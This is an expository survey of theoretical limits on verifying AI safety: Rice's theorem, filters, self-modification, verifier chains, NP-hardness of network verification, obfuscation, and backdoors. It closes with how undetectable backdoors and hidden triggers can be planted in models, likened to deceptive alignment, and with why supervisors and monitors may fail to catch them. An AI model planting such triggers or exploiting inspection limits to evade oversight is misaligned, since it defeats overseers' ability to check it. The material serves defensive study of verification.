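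One method starts with a finite set of components that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Every model built from them also has the property, so the guarantee covers infinitely many models. The difficulty is finding such operations. In the paper's worked example, the property is halting. Each layer of a neural network finishes its calculation, so any finite stack of layers does too. Safety often doesn't carry over so easily. Two payment agents that each respect a limit of $1,000 can together send $2,000, and Großmann similarly observes that individually aligned systems can form harmful groups.

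The paper's other method is a filter, which works for any model:

```
def filtered(i):
    o = model(i)
    if judge(i, o):
        return o
    return default(i)       # an output the judge accepts
```

`filtered` returns only outputs that the judge accepts, whatever the model does. The `if` line in the payment agent is this kind of filter.

If the judge would accept all of a model's outputs, the filter never changes any of them. Adding the filter to such a model therefore produces a program with exactly the same outputs and a short proof of safety. No algorithm can pick out all the safe models, but the author of a safe model can always supply it in a form that an inspector can check. This works even for the agent in the previous section that sends $5,000 if ZFC is inconsistent. Adding an `if` line that blocks payments over the limit makes the agent provably safe, and if ZFC is consistent,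 the agent behaves exactly as it did before.

The drawback is that the judge has to run every time, and somebody has to write it. Melo and colleagues call writing the judge the main practical difficulty. A judge for a $1,000 limit needs one comparison, but a judge for "pay only genuine invoices" has to distinguish genuine invoices from fake ones. If the judge is faulty, the filter guarantees only that the agent will pass the faulty judge's test.

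The paper's title refers to a further claim, that if an AI system is certain to halt, its other properties, including alignment, become decidable. This is wrong as stated. The programs described in the previous section always give an answer, but no algorithm can decide which of them ever give an answer above 1,000. The paper's calculation also assumes that every input has the same fixed length. If that length is *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and an inspector with enough time could try them all.

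Melo and colleagues also propose a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps. This makes the system's properties decidable, because a program with the same step limit for every input can read only a limited amount of any input.

Halting becomes a problem when a model works as an agent. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates a signal to stop, and developers cut it off after a fixed length in case it never does. An agent program calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished, which may never happen. Melo and colleagues also mention a technique that deliberately prolongs a model's thinking by suppressing its signal that it has finished and adding the word "Wait". They conclude that an agent's alignment may be undecidable even if each call to the model halts, because the judge may never receive an output to evaluate.

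That conclusion holds if the judge sees only the final result. If the judge checks each action before the agent carries it out, the agent can run forever without breaking a prohibition, as the payment agent does. Whether an agent halts matters more when it is required to finish something.

The paper also suggests giving the agent an objective that subtracts from its reward a penalty that grows over time, so that eventually no reward is worth continuing for. The agent would then stop if it actually pursued this objective. But the paper's original question was how anyone could know whether an AI pursues the objective its developers specified. This solution assumes an answer to that question, whereas a counter outside the model doesn't depend on what the model pursues.

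### All finite machines and all later versions

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that limiting AI systems to finite machines that halt doesn't solve the problem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an inspector could in principle check any one finite system by exhaustive search, but requires a guarantee that covers every finite configuration because a system that modifies itself could turn into many others.

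It then applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with some relations between them, such as a set of people and who is older than whom. The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of the machine, from its first step to the step where it halts. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if the machine halts, so the negation of the sentence is true in all finite structures if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any given sentence is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

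The theorem is correct, but it concerns arbitrary sentences, and an inspector wants to prove a particular one. Many particular sentences about all finite structures are easy to prove, such as that every non-empty finite queue has a last person. The proof of the payment agent's limit also holds for any amount of memory, as long as the machine does arithmetic correctly.

The paper's main result represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. It shows that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. This follows from applying Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status". As stated, the result covers only definitions of safety under which a program that never answers is unsafe, which excludes prohibitions such as a spending limit. But this restriction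 isn't necessary. If the rule always turns two programs that compute the same function into next versions that compute the same function as each other, Rice's theorem applies whenever at least one program keeps its safety status and at least one doesn't.

The paper infers from this result that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether the next one will be. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The inference is invalid, as the paper's own example of a suitable rule shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule turns every program into one that gives an output only when the input is 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so if we know that the current version is safe, we can always correctly say that the next one won't be. The question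 was undecidable only because we might not know whether the current version is safe.

The claim is true for a different rule. Suppose "safe" means never giving an output above 1,000, and the rule multiplies every output of a program by 5,000. We can modify the program `prompt` from the previous section so that it runs `p` on `i` for `n` steps, then returns 1 instead of 5,000 if `p` has halted, and 0 if not. This program is safe because it never returns more than 1. But its next version returns 5,000 for some `n` exactly when `p` halts on `i`, so no algorithm can always tell whether the next version of a safe program will be safe.

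An inspector who faces such a rule can refuse to allow it. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem doesn't apply if the system may make only certain kinds of change, but says this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The sacrifice may be small. Suppose the payment agent may rewrite `choose` in any way, any number of times, but has to leave the other lines alone and keep `choose` in its sandbox. Its decisions could keep improving forever, and the original proof would cover every version.

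This agent would not count as general under the paper's definition, which includes unrestricted self-modification. Systems that are general in that sense are unsurprisingly difficult to certify, but the definition doesn't show that an AI needs unrestricted self-modification to do the work people want from it.

### Verifiers that see only outputs

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that certifying an AI over an unlimited range of inputs faces two independent barriers. One is computational. It is undecidable whether a system behaves acceptably on every input if the system can simulate any Turing machine. For ordinary neural networks, the question is NP-hard, so no known method answers it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Agarwal puts current language models in the NP-hard group because their context and numerical precision are limited.

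The other barrier is statistical. A fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems can give the same outputs on all of those but differ on others. Agarwal's example is a system with one parameter, θ, which outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest. Inputs range from 0 to 1, and the system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. If a verifier tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9, a system with θ = 0.04 gives the same outputs as one with θ = 0.06. A sound verifier has to refuse the second, so it also has to refuse the first, along with every other aligned system. More inputs help, but for any number *n* of them, there can be a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(*n*+1)) wide that a sound verifier has to refuse.

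An inspector with the code can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which takes one step and always gives the right answer. The paper's definition of a verifier allows this, since the verifier receives the system as its input, but the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by trying inputs. The statistical barrier therefore limits only verifiers that rely on testing.

Agarwal's overall conclusion, that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, still holds because the computational barrier alone implies it. It still allows a verifier to have any two of these properties, and an inspector can manage with one that is sound and fast but rejects some safe systems. Großmann cites Agarwal, as well as Alfonseca and colleagues, in arguing that alignment is not solvable, but also accepts that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

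Agarwal tested a sound and fast method on a small neural network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method tracks ranges of values, like the checkers described earlier. It certified the network on boxes covering up to 49% of that region, but reached no verdict on boxes covering 64% or more because its ranges became too wide. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but the method covers infinitely many inputs at once instead of trying them individually. The network may also have broken the rule somewhere, since its accuracy on a grid of test points was 95%. If so, the method was right not to certify the whole region.

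Gumbau Mezquita's results about practical verification have the same limitation. They concern verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage of its development. Anyone who knows these inputs can build a system that behaves well on them and badly on all others, so that it passes every test but is never safe. This is a serious warning about testing, but the paper extends it to all verifiers that finish in finite time, on the grounds that none of them can examine infinitely many behaviours one by one. A proof can cover infinitely many behaviours without examining each one, as the proof about `spent` does.

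### Who verifies the verifier?

People could also use a second AI to supervise the first, a third to supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never produces a guarantee, because a supervisor that verifies everything a general AI might do must be able to represent all of it, and so must be able to simulate any Turing machine. The supervisor would therefore be a general AI itself. It would also modify itself, so its future reliability would be just as hard to certify, and the top supervisor would remain uncertified however many we added.

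This argument depends mainly on the claim that any adequate supervisor must be a general AI, and the reasoning behind that claim fails. A Python interpreter can simulate any Turing machine, given enough memory, without being a general AI. If the AI supplies a proof about its own behaviour, the supervisor only has to check the proof and doesn't need to represent everything the AI might do. A proof checker can be as simple as HOL Light. A supervisor also doesn't have to modify itself. The chain of supervisors can therefore end with a small, fixed program that people can examine.

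A fairer criticism of proof-checking, from Gumbau Mezquita, is that an AI required to prove its actions safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long or complicated. It would also have to wait for approval after each modification, or the new version would act before anyone had checked it.

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that we can trust a proof only as much as we trust whoever or whatever checked it. That checker needs checking too, and so does the next one, so we can become more confident but never certain. He also argues that AI cannot be verified, because an AI can itself serve as a verifier, and verifiers cannot be verified.

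Yampolskiy's conclusion follows if "verified" means "shown to be safe with complete certainty", but not if it means that we have good enough reason to rely on a system. In the first sense, nobody has verified Pythagoras' theorem either, so the argument doesn't show that AI is a special case. Yampolskiy himself writes that methods such as probabilistic verification should give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". In his acknowledgements, he also says that his own argument is probably correct, but not certain to be.

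He also proposes that, in general, the more intelligent and capable a system is, the less likely we are to be able to predict, control or verify it. He compares this trade-off to pairs of quantities in physics, such as position and momentum, that nobody can measure precisely at the same time. The physical principle has a mathematical derivation, but he doesn't offer one for his trade-off. In support, he quotes Klein, a specialist in formal methods, who says we can't verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected behaviour because we don't know what it will do. But the payment agent's limit holds however unexpected its choices are.

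Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, uses unverifiability as part of a broader argument that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He focuses on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also work for easier cases. But a problem that is unsolvable in the hardest case may still be solvable in others, and Yampolskiy agrees that people can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe from its source code. He replies that we will eventually have to face the hardest case, and that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. That reply rests on judgements about how AI will develop and how much risk people should accept, which theorems about programs can't settle. The theorems also don't show at what point, between a tic-tac-toe program and a self-improving superintelligence, verification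 becomes impossible.

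## Does it help that real computers are finite?

The proofs by Turing and Rice need machines with unlimited memory and time, but a real computer with *b* bits of memory has only 2^*b* possible configurations. If it receives no further input, it must halt or repeat a configuration within 2^*b* steps, so an inspector could in principle try every input and follow each run to that point. The behavior of any one finite machine is therefore decidable, as Gumbau Mezquita accepted, but the time needed to decide it is a problem.

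### The cost of trying every input

Suppose a large data centre has a million AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and that checking an input takes only one operation. Together the chips could check about 3 × 10^28 inputs a year.

| Length of input | Equivalent in text | Possible inputs | Years to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 12 characters | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 1.1 × 10^301 | 3 × 10^272 |
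| 1,000,000 bits | about 20,000 words | 10^301,030 | 3 × 10^301,001 |

One operation per input is a large underestimate. For a neural network that needs a trillion operations per input, the first figure would rise from 40 years to 40 trillion years. Faster hardware hardly helps, because each extra bit of input doubles the work. A data centre a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

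A program with limited memory can still run for a very long time. It needs only 100 bits of memory to count through 2^100 values and then send $5,000. At a billion counts a second, it would send the money after 40 trillion years.

### No general shortcut

No general method lets an inspector work out the result of a long run in much less time than the run takes. A small change to Turing's argument shows this. Suppose `halts_within(text, data, T)` always correctly determines whether a program halts within `T` steps. It could do this by running the program for `T` steps, so the question is whether it can be much faster.

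```
def contrary(text):
    T = 2 ** len(text)
    if halts_within(text, text, T):
        while True:
            pass            # run forever
    else:
        return              # stop at once
```

Suppose `contrary` is run on its own text. If `halts_within` returns True, `contrary` runs forever, so the answer was wrong. If it returns False, `contrary` stops immediately afterwards, so the answer is right only if `T` steps have already passed, nearly all of them inside `halts_within`. A method that is always right therefore takes almost as long on this program as running it for `T` steps would. Each character of comments added to `contrary` doubles `T`, so the same is true for limits as large as we like.

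This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. In its modern form, it covers any time limit *T*(*n*) that is easy to compute. For each such limit, some program can answer a particular yes/no question about inputs of length *n* in about *T*(*n*) steps, but no program can answer it in a time that grows more slowly than *T*(*n*)/log *T*(*n*). The theorem doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Like the halting problem, though, it concerns methods that must work for every program. Individual programs can still be easy to predict, as with the counting program above, where anyone who reads the code can see when it will pay out.

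### Ruling out a bad output

Once we fix the length of the input and the number of steps, we can replace a program with a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with no loops. The circuit isn't much bigger than the run it replaces. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites the standard result that a circuit with on the order of *T* log *T* gates can replace a Turing machine running for *T* steps.

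Here is a tiny circuit for an agent that decides whether to pay an invoice. The owner never wants it to pay a large invoice from an unknown supplier without approval.

```
pay = (known or approved or urgent) and (not large or known or approved)
bad = pay and large and not known and not approved
```

The four inputs give 16 cases, and `bad` is false in all of them. If somebody adds `or urgent` to the second pair of brackets, `bad` becomes true in exactly one case, an unapproved invoice that is large, urgent and from an unknown supplier.

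That one case, which anybody can check, proves that the altered circuit is unsafe. Proving the original safe by trial requires testing all 16 cases, and a circuit with 100 inputs would have 2^100. A yes/no question is an NP question if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is a coNP question if every "no" has such a proof. "Does some input trigger the bad output?" is an NP question, and "Does no input trigger it?" is a coNP question. Unsafety was also easier to confirm than safety for programs with no time limit.

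Each question is also complete for its class, meaning that every other question in the class reduces to it. For any puzzle whose solutions a program can check quickly, such as a very large sudoku, we can turn the checking program into a circuit that takes a proposed solution as input. If we treat "correct" as the bad output, the circuit can produce the bad output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast general method for ruling out bad outputs would therefore settle whether any such puzzle has a solution, and P, the class of questions that programs can answer quickly, would equal NP.

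Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, then whatever proof system the inspector uses, some safe circuits have no reasonably short proof of safety, so even an honest author cannot supply one. The author can still make the proof trivial by adding a filter like the one in the previous section, replacing `pay` with `pay and not bad`.

### How hard the problem is believed to be

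Nobody has proved that ruling out bad outputs is hard. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) notes that, for general-purpose computers without a separate limit on memory, there is still no proof that satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, takes more than linear time. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* explains that the only known way to handle fast algorithms in general is to simulate them, and that simulation is known to be too weak to settle the question.

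Researchers therefore work from hypotheses, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted one of the main ones, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each joining at most three variables or their negations with "or". Any circuit can be rewritten in this form with one new variable per gate. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that needs only about 1.618^*n*. With 100 variables, this algorithm would take the imaginary data centre about a second instead of 40 years, but with 1,000 variables it would still take about 10^180 years.

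The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time of this kind, with some base above 1. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. The proof is formalised in Lean. OpenAI's model independently found a similar result. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had a simpler 18-page proof a month later.

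An inspector gains almost nothing from this in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. In theory, the new algorithms reduce the exponent from *n* to something that grows only slightly more slowly. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most hardness results built on the exponential time hypothesis survive, slightly weakened, under a hypothesis from 1990. The 1990 hypothesis implies that no algorithm for 3-SAT runs in 2^(*n*^0.9) steps, or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.9. Even an algorithm that ran in 2^(*n*^0.9) steps would need about 2^251,000 steps for a million variables.

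### Neural networks

Many neural networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. As Agarwal recounts, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete. They are hard to verify because ReLU units can act as logic gates. If *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, then ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) is "*x* and *y*", 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*) is "*x* or *y*", and 1 − *x* is "not *x*". A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but a few more units can detect these, because ReLU(1 − 2*x*) + ReLU(2*x* − 1) equals 1 only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1. Any circuit can therefore be turned into a network of about the same size, so ruling out a bad output is at least as hard for networks as it is for circuits.

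*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-hard even for ReLU networks whose layers are only four units wide. It remains NP-hard when the verifier only has to distinguish acceptable outputs from ones that miss by a clear margin.

A small network in Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows how an exact check works. It has two inputs and three ReLU units, and its output is

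0.24 ReLU(0.33*x* + 0.2*y*) + 0.84 ReLU(1.13*y* − 0.1*x*) + 0.97 ReLU(1.03*x* − 1.03*y*) + 0.07.

Bollig says it isn't clear what this network computes. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it seems to return roughly the larger number. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether this holds for all inputs (*x*, *y*) from 0 to 10. Each ReLU unit is either on (its total is positive) or off, and once we know which units are on, the output is a linear formula. The first unit's total is never negative in this range, and the other two units can't both be off unless both inputs are 0, so there are only three cases. In two of them, the output is within 0.07 of the larger input. In the third, where *y* is less than about 0.09*x*, the error grows with *x*, and the input (10, 0) gives 10.853.

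Checking three cases therefore covers infinitely many inputs and finds an error that testing the three sample inputs missed. But *n* units can have up to 2^*n* on/off combinations, so this method can also take exponential time.

A recurrent network can read a sequence of any length, taking one item at a time and updating a fixed set of stored numbers. Bollig's notes include a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether it accepts any input at all. Such results assume exact arithmetic and inputs of unlimited length. With exact arithmetic, one stored number can hold an unlimited amount of data. For example, 0.1011 can represent the symbols 1, 0, 1, 1, and the network can add a symbol at the front by dividing by ten and putting the new digit in the first decimal place. Inputs of unlimited length give the network unlimited time. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability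 in State Space Models* (2025) proves undecidability for a related architecture by reduction from the halting problem for Minsky machines, simple computers whose counters can grow without limit.

The question becomes decidable when precision is fixed. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that a recurrent network storing *D* numbers of *k* bits each is a finite machine with 2^(*kD*) states. An inspector can in principle explore every state, but a thousand 16-bit numbers give 2^16,000 of them.

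The main result is about transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Even with fixed precision, deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one text, of any length, is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that need at most an exponential amount of memory. The problem is therefore provably intractable, whether or not P equals NP. A small transformer can check that a text counts correctly up to a doubly exponential number, of the form 2^(2^*N*), so the shortest text it accepts can be about that long. The proof uses a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other.

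No such text would fit into a real model's context window. If we consider only texts short enough for the model to read, one bad text is again a practical proof of a violation, and ruling out every bad text is a coNP problem, as it is for circuits.

### From hard verification to limits on capability

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that computational demands like these limit how capable an AI can safely be. A more capable AI could do more damage, so society will tolerate only a smaller probability of catastrophe. More capable systems can also represent more complicated behaviour, which makes verification take exponentially more computation. Past some point, providing the required guarantee becomes infeasible. Developers must then limit capability, accept a risk they can't measure, or find a new approach to safety.

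Yao proves that verification is coNP-complete by building a policy from a logical formula, so that the policy is safe exactly when the formula is always true. This result applies to the whole class of policies an expressive architecture could contain. A particular system with that architecture isn't necessarily hard to verify, as the example of the payment agent's spending limit shows.

Yao also claims that the result applies to realistic safety standards, such as one failure per billion decisions. The theorem covers an error tolerance only if it is smaller than the smallest possible non-zero error rate, which is 2^−*m* for *m*-bit inputs that are all equally likely. That rate is larger than one in a billion only if *m* is 29 or less, and an inspector can try all the inputs that short. Yao writes that this standard falls in the intractable region "for any sufficiently complex system", but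 the smallest possible rate shrinks as inputs get longer, so the theorem does not cover the standard for systems with inputs of 30 bits or more. An inspector can test those systems on randomly chosen inputs. Three billion tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, and at a thousand tests a second this would take 35 days.

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable, misaligned AI would search for rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so good average performance is not enough. This is a good reason to demand guarantees that cover every input. But coNP-completeness is about the worst case over programs, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can't make a proof about a particular program any harder to find. The worst case over programs matters when an adversary writes the program or sets its weights. Yao notes, for example,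 that a program's author could use cryptography to hide a trigger.

Another of Yao's theorems is that safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so training will almost never find one. Bollig's small network is a counterexample for at least some safety requirements. For inputs from 0 to 10, its output never exceeds 10.853, so it obeys the rule "never output more than 11" and would still obey it if we changed every weight slightly. Networks that obey the rule therefore fill a region with positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met a safety threshold of 1%.

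Yao's broadest argument is that we use machine learning because we can't write down all the rules, but safety requires all of them. Bollig partly agrees. If we could define exactly which pictures show a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise them. But we can define other useful properties, such as that a small change to a picture must not completely change the answer. Yao's argument is therefore a strong objection to trying to prove that an AI is "helpful", but a weak objection to trying to prove that it stays within a spending limit.

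### Networks made to be checked

Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how hard a program is to check when its author wanted checking to be easy. Restricting the form of a problem can remove the difficulty. For example, a fast algorithm exists for satisfiability problems in which each condition joins only two variables instead of three. Even without such a restriction, engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to solve formulas with very many variables, because formulas from real designs tend to have structure the solvers can exploit.

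Developers can give a neural network similar structure. In Bollig's example, one of the three units never switched off in the range we cared about, which halved the number of combinations. If training rewards a network for having units that stay on or stay off throughout the relevant range, an exact check has far fewer cases to consider. If only 20 of a network's million units can switch, there are at most about a million cases instead of 2^1,000,000. The complexity results leave open whether anyone can train a capable network this way.

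These results do suggest that making a network checkable may require making it larger or less capable. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for some tasks, a transformer can be exponentially smaller than any recurrent network that does the same job, and doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent finite automaton, a type of machine that is easy to check relative to its size. Each state of such an automaton would be simple to check, but there would be far too many states to write down. These are again the most extreme cases, so we can't infer from them how much larger or less capable a checkable network would have to be for an ordinary task such as judging invoices.

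## What can code reveal that running the program cannot?

People sometimes take Rice's theorem to mean that the only useful thing to do with a program is to run it, which is one of two interpretations given in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017). If this were true of real inspectors, they would lose nothing if an agent's owner kept the code secret and let them test the agent instead.

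For some programs, the code clearly reveals things that running the program cannot. The proof of the $1,000 limit used a few lines of code to cover every possible request, which no number of tests could do. But that code was easy to read, and it is less clear whether code has to reveal anything more than tests do when its author has tried to make it unreadable.

Researchers usually study this question for circuits and for efficient inspectors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. (An inspector with unlimited time could run a circuit on every input and would never need the code.) Researchers compare an inspector who has the code with one who can only make queries, that is, choose inputs and see the outputs.

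### A secret that scrambling cannot hide

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. A company might use one to sell software without revealing how it works. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, revised from a 2001 paper) defines a perfect obfuscator. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original and be at most polynomially larger and slower. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that if an efficient algorithm can answer a yes/no question from the obfuscated code, another efficient algorithm can answer it about as well from only the program's size and its outputs on chosen inputs.

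They proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their counterexample works roughly like this:

```
def agent(mode, x):
    if mode == "request":
        return REPLY if x == PASSWORD else 0
    if mode == "test":            # x is the text of a program
        return 1 if run(x, "request", PASSWORD) == REPLY else 0
```

`PASSWORD` and `REPLY` are random 128-bit numbers, and `run` times out after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the program has a harmless twin, identical except that it always returns 0 in request mode. An inspector wants to know which of the two programs it has.

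With queries alone, the inspector has to guess the password or submit a program that happens to give the right reply to it. Each attempt has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of success. The reply has to be secret too, because an inspector who knew it could submit a program that gives this reply only to passwords starting with 0, see whether the test succeeds, and find the rest of the password one bit at a time.

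An inspector who has the code can run the program in test mode on its own text. The agent returns 1 and the twin returns 0. The inspector doesn't have to understand the code, and the test works no matter how thoroughly somebody has scrambled it, because the scrambled version still gives the right reply to the password.

Circuits are more difficult because a circuit takes inputs of a fixed length, and its scrambled version may be too long to use as an input. Barak and colleagues solved this by having the circuit provide the password in encrypted form and carry out single logic gates on encrypted values. The inspector can then work through a circuit of any size, one gate at a time. This construction needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already assumes they exist. In the strongest form of the result, an inspector can recover the complete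 original source code from any working copy, while queries don't reveal even one particular bit about it.

The paper calls its counterexample "somewhat contrived". The counterexample proves that scrambling can't hide the secrets in some programs from someone who has the code, but it might still hide those in ordinary programs.

### Rice's theorem for efficient inspectors

Barak and colleagues also looked for a version of Rice's theorem about circuits. Replacing "undecidable" with "hard to decide" isn't enough, because some non-trivial behavioural properties are easy to decide. For example, an inspector can decide whether a circuit outputs 0 when all the input bits are 0 by running it once. The researchers therefore conjectured that having the code gives no advantage over running the circuit: if an efficient algorithm can decide a behavioural property from a circuit's code, another can decide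 it from queries and the circuit's size. Later authors call this the Black-Box Hypothesis.

If one-way functions exist, a program's code can reveal facts about its behaviour that no efficient series of tests would. Barak and colleagues showed this by refuting one version of the conjecture that code gives no such advantage, in which the inspector has to be right only about circuits from a particular family. Each circuit in their family has a hidden bit, which counts as a behavioural property because any two circuits that compute the same function have the same bit. An inspector with the code can recover the original circuit and read the bit, while one with only queries can do no better than guess.

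The original hypothesis covers all circuits, and *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) describes it as a major open problem. The hidden bit doesn't settle it, because an inspector who might receive any circuit would also have to confirm that it belongs to the family. It is hard to rule out that the circuit differs from a member on a single input.

Proving the hypothesis would also prove that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, an inspector could quickly tell from a circuit's code whether any input makes it output 1, while one who could only run the circuit might have to try nearly all 2^*n* inputs.

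Refuting it may be hard too. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that certain kinds of counterexample would give a faster way to find out whether a circuit ever outputs 1. For example, an inspector who could tell from a circuit's code whether it outputs 1 for an odd number of inputs could also tell whether a circuit ever outputs 1. A standard randomised technique turns a circuit that outputs 1 for some inputs into one that, with reasonable probability, does so for exactly one input, which is an odd number. The same technique turns a circuit that never outputs 1 into another that never does, and zero is even.

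Chapman and Williams proved the hypothesis for some very weak inspectors, such as a circuit of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers, however long its input. Such a circuit can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose it could decide some non-trivial behavioural property. For any string *y*, we can write a circuit that first counts the 1s in *y*. If the number is odd, it behaves like a circuit that has the property, and otherwise like one that lacks it. By checking this circuit for the property, the inspector would determine whether *y* has an odd number of 1s, which is impossible. The argument resembles the proof of Rice's theorem, but uses counting 1s instead of the halting problem.

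These inspectors therefore can't learn anything about an arbitrary circuit's behaviour from its code. Chapman and Williams found it counterintuitive that making the circuits more powerful helps prove this, since more powerful code might have given the inspector more to find. The result doesn't apply to an ordinary computer, because it is a much stronger inspector.

### What scrambling can hide

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal that their counterexample doesn't rule out. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* only has to guarantee that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function.

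With unlimited time, the obfuscator can easily achieve this by listing all circuits of that size in alphabetical order and outputting the first one that computes the right function. Two equivalent circuits then have identical obfuscated versions. An efficient method is much harder to find, but *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build one for all circuits of polynomial size. The proof assumes that four cryptographic problems are hard, two of which involve solving equations with random errors added.

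The guarantee implies that an indistinguishability obfuscator hides as much as any other obfuscator would, as long as the circuit is padded first. Suppose somebody invents a new obfuscator that seems better. We could scramble a circuit with the new obfuscator and then scramble its output with the indistinguishability obfuscator. We could also pad the original circuit to the size of the new obfuscator's output and use only the indistinguishability obfuscator. In both cases, the indistinguishability obfuscator receives a circuit of the same size that computes the same function, so no efficient algorithm can tell the final results apart.

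Obfuscation can hide useful evidence from an inspector. In the previous section, someone who wrote a safe circuit could make its safety obvious by replacing the output `pay` with `pay and not bad`, which doesn't change what a safe circuit does. After obfuscation, the circuit is just as safe, but an inspector can't tell whether it includes this filter. An inspector who insists on readable code or a proof can refuse the obfuscated version.

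Obfuscation can also hide harmful behaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and alters a program so that its output changes on the trigger but stays the same on almost all other inputs. The defender gets the altered program and has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Part of the motivation is an analogy in the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which compares a program containing a hidden trigger with an AI that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later.

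If computing time is unlimited, defence in this game is exactly as hard as learning, working out what a function does from examples of its inputs and outputs. If both sides have to be efficient, defence is easier than learning. For instance, small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, are easier to defend than to learn. But Christiano and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation to prove that no efficient defence works if the program can be any circuit of polynomial size. This holds even though the defender has the whole program and the attacker can't choose the trigger.

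### Hidden behaviour in neural networks

A bank might pay an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that puts a backdoor in the network. The network might still perform well on the bank's tests, but anyone with a secret key could get any application approved by changing it very slightly. The company could then sell applicants advice on which digits of the loan amount to change.

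"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. The first holds for every model, but only against inspectors who can do no more than query it. If digital signatures are secure, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that no efficient inspector without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

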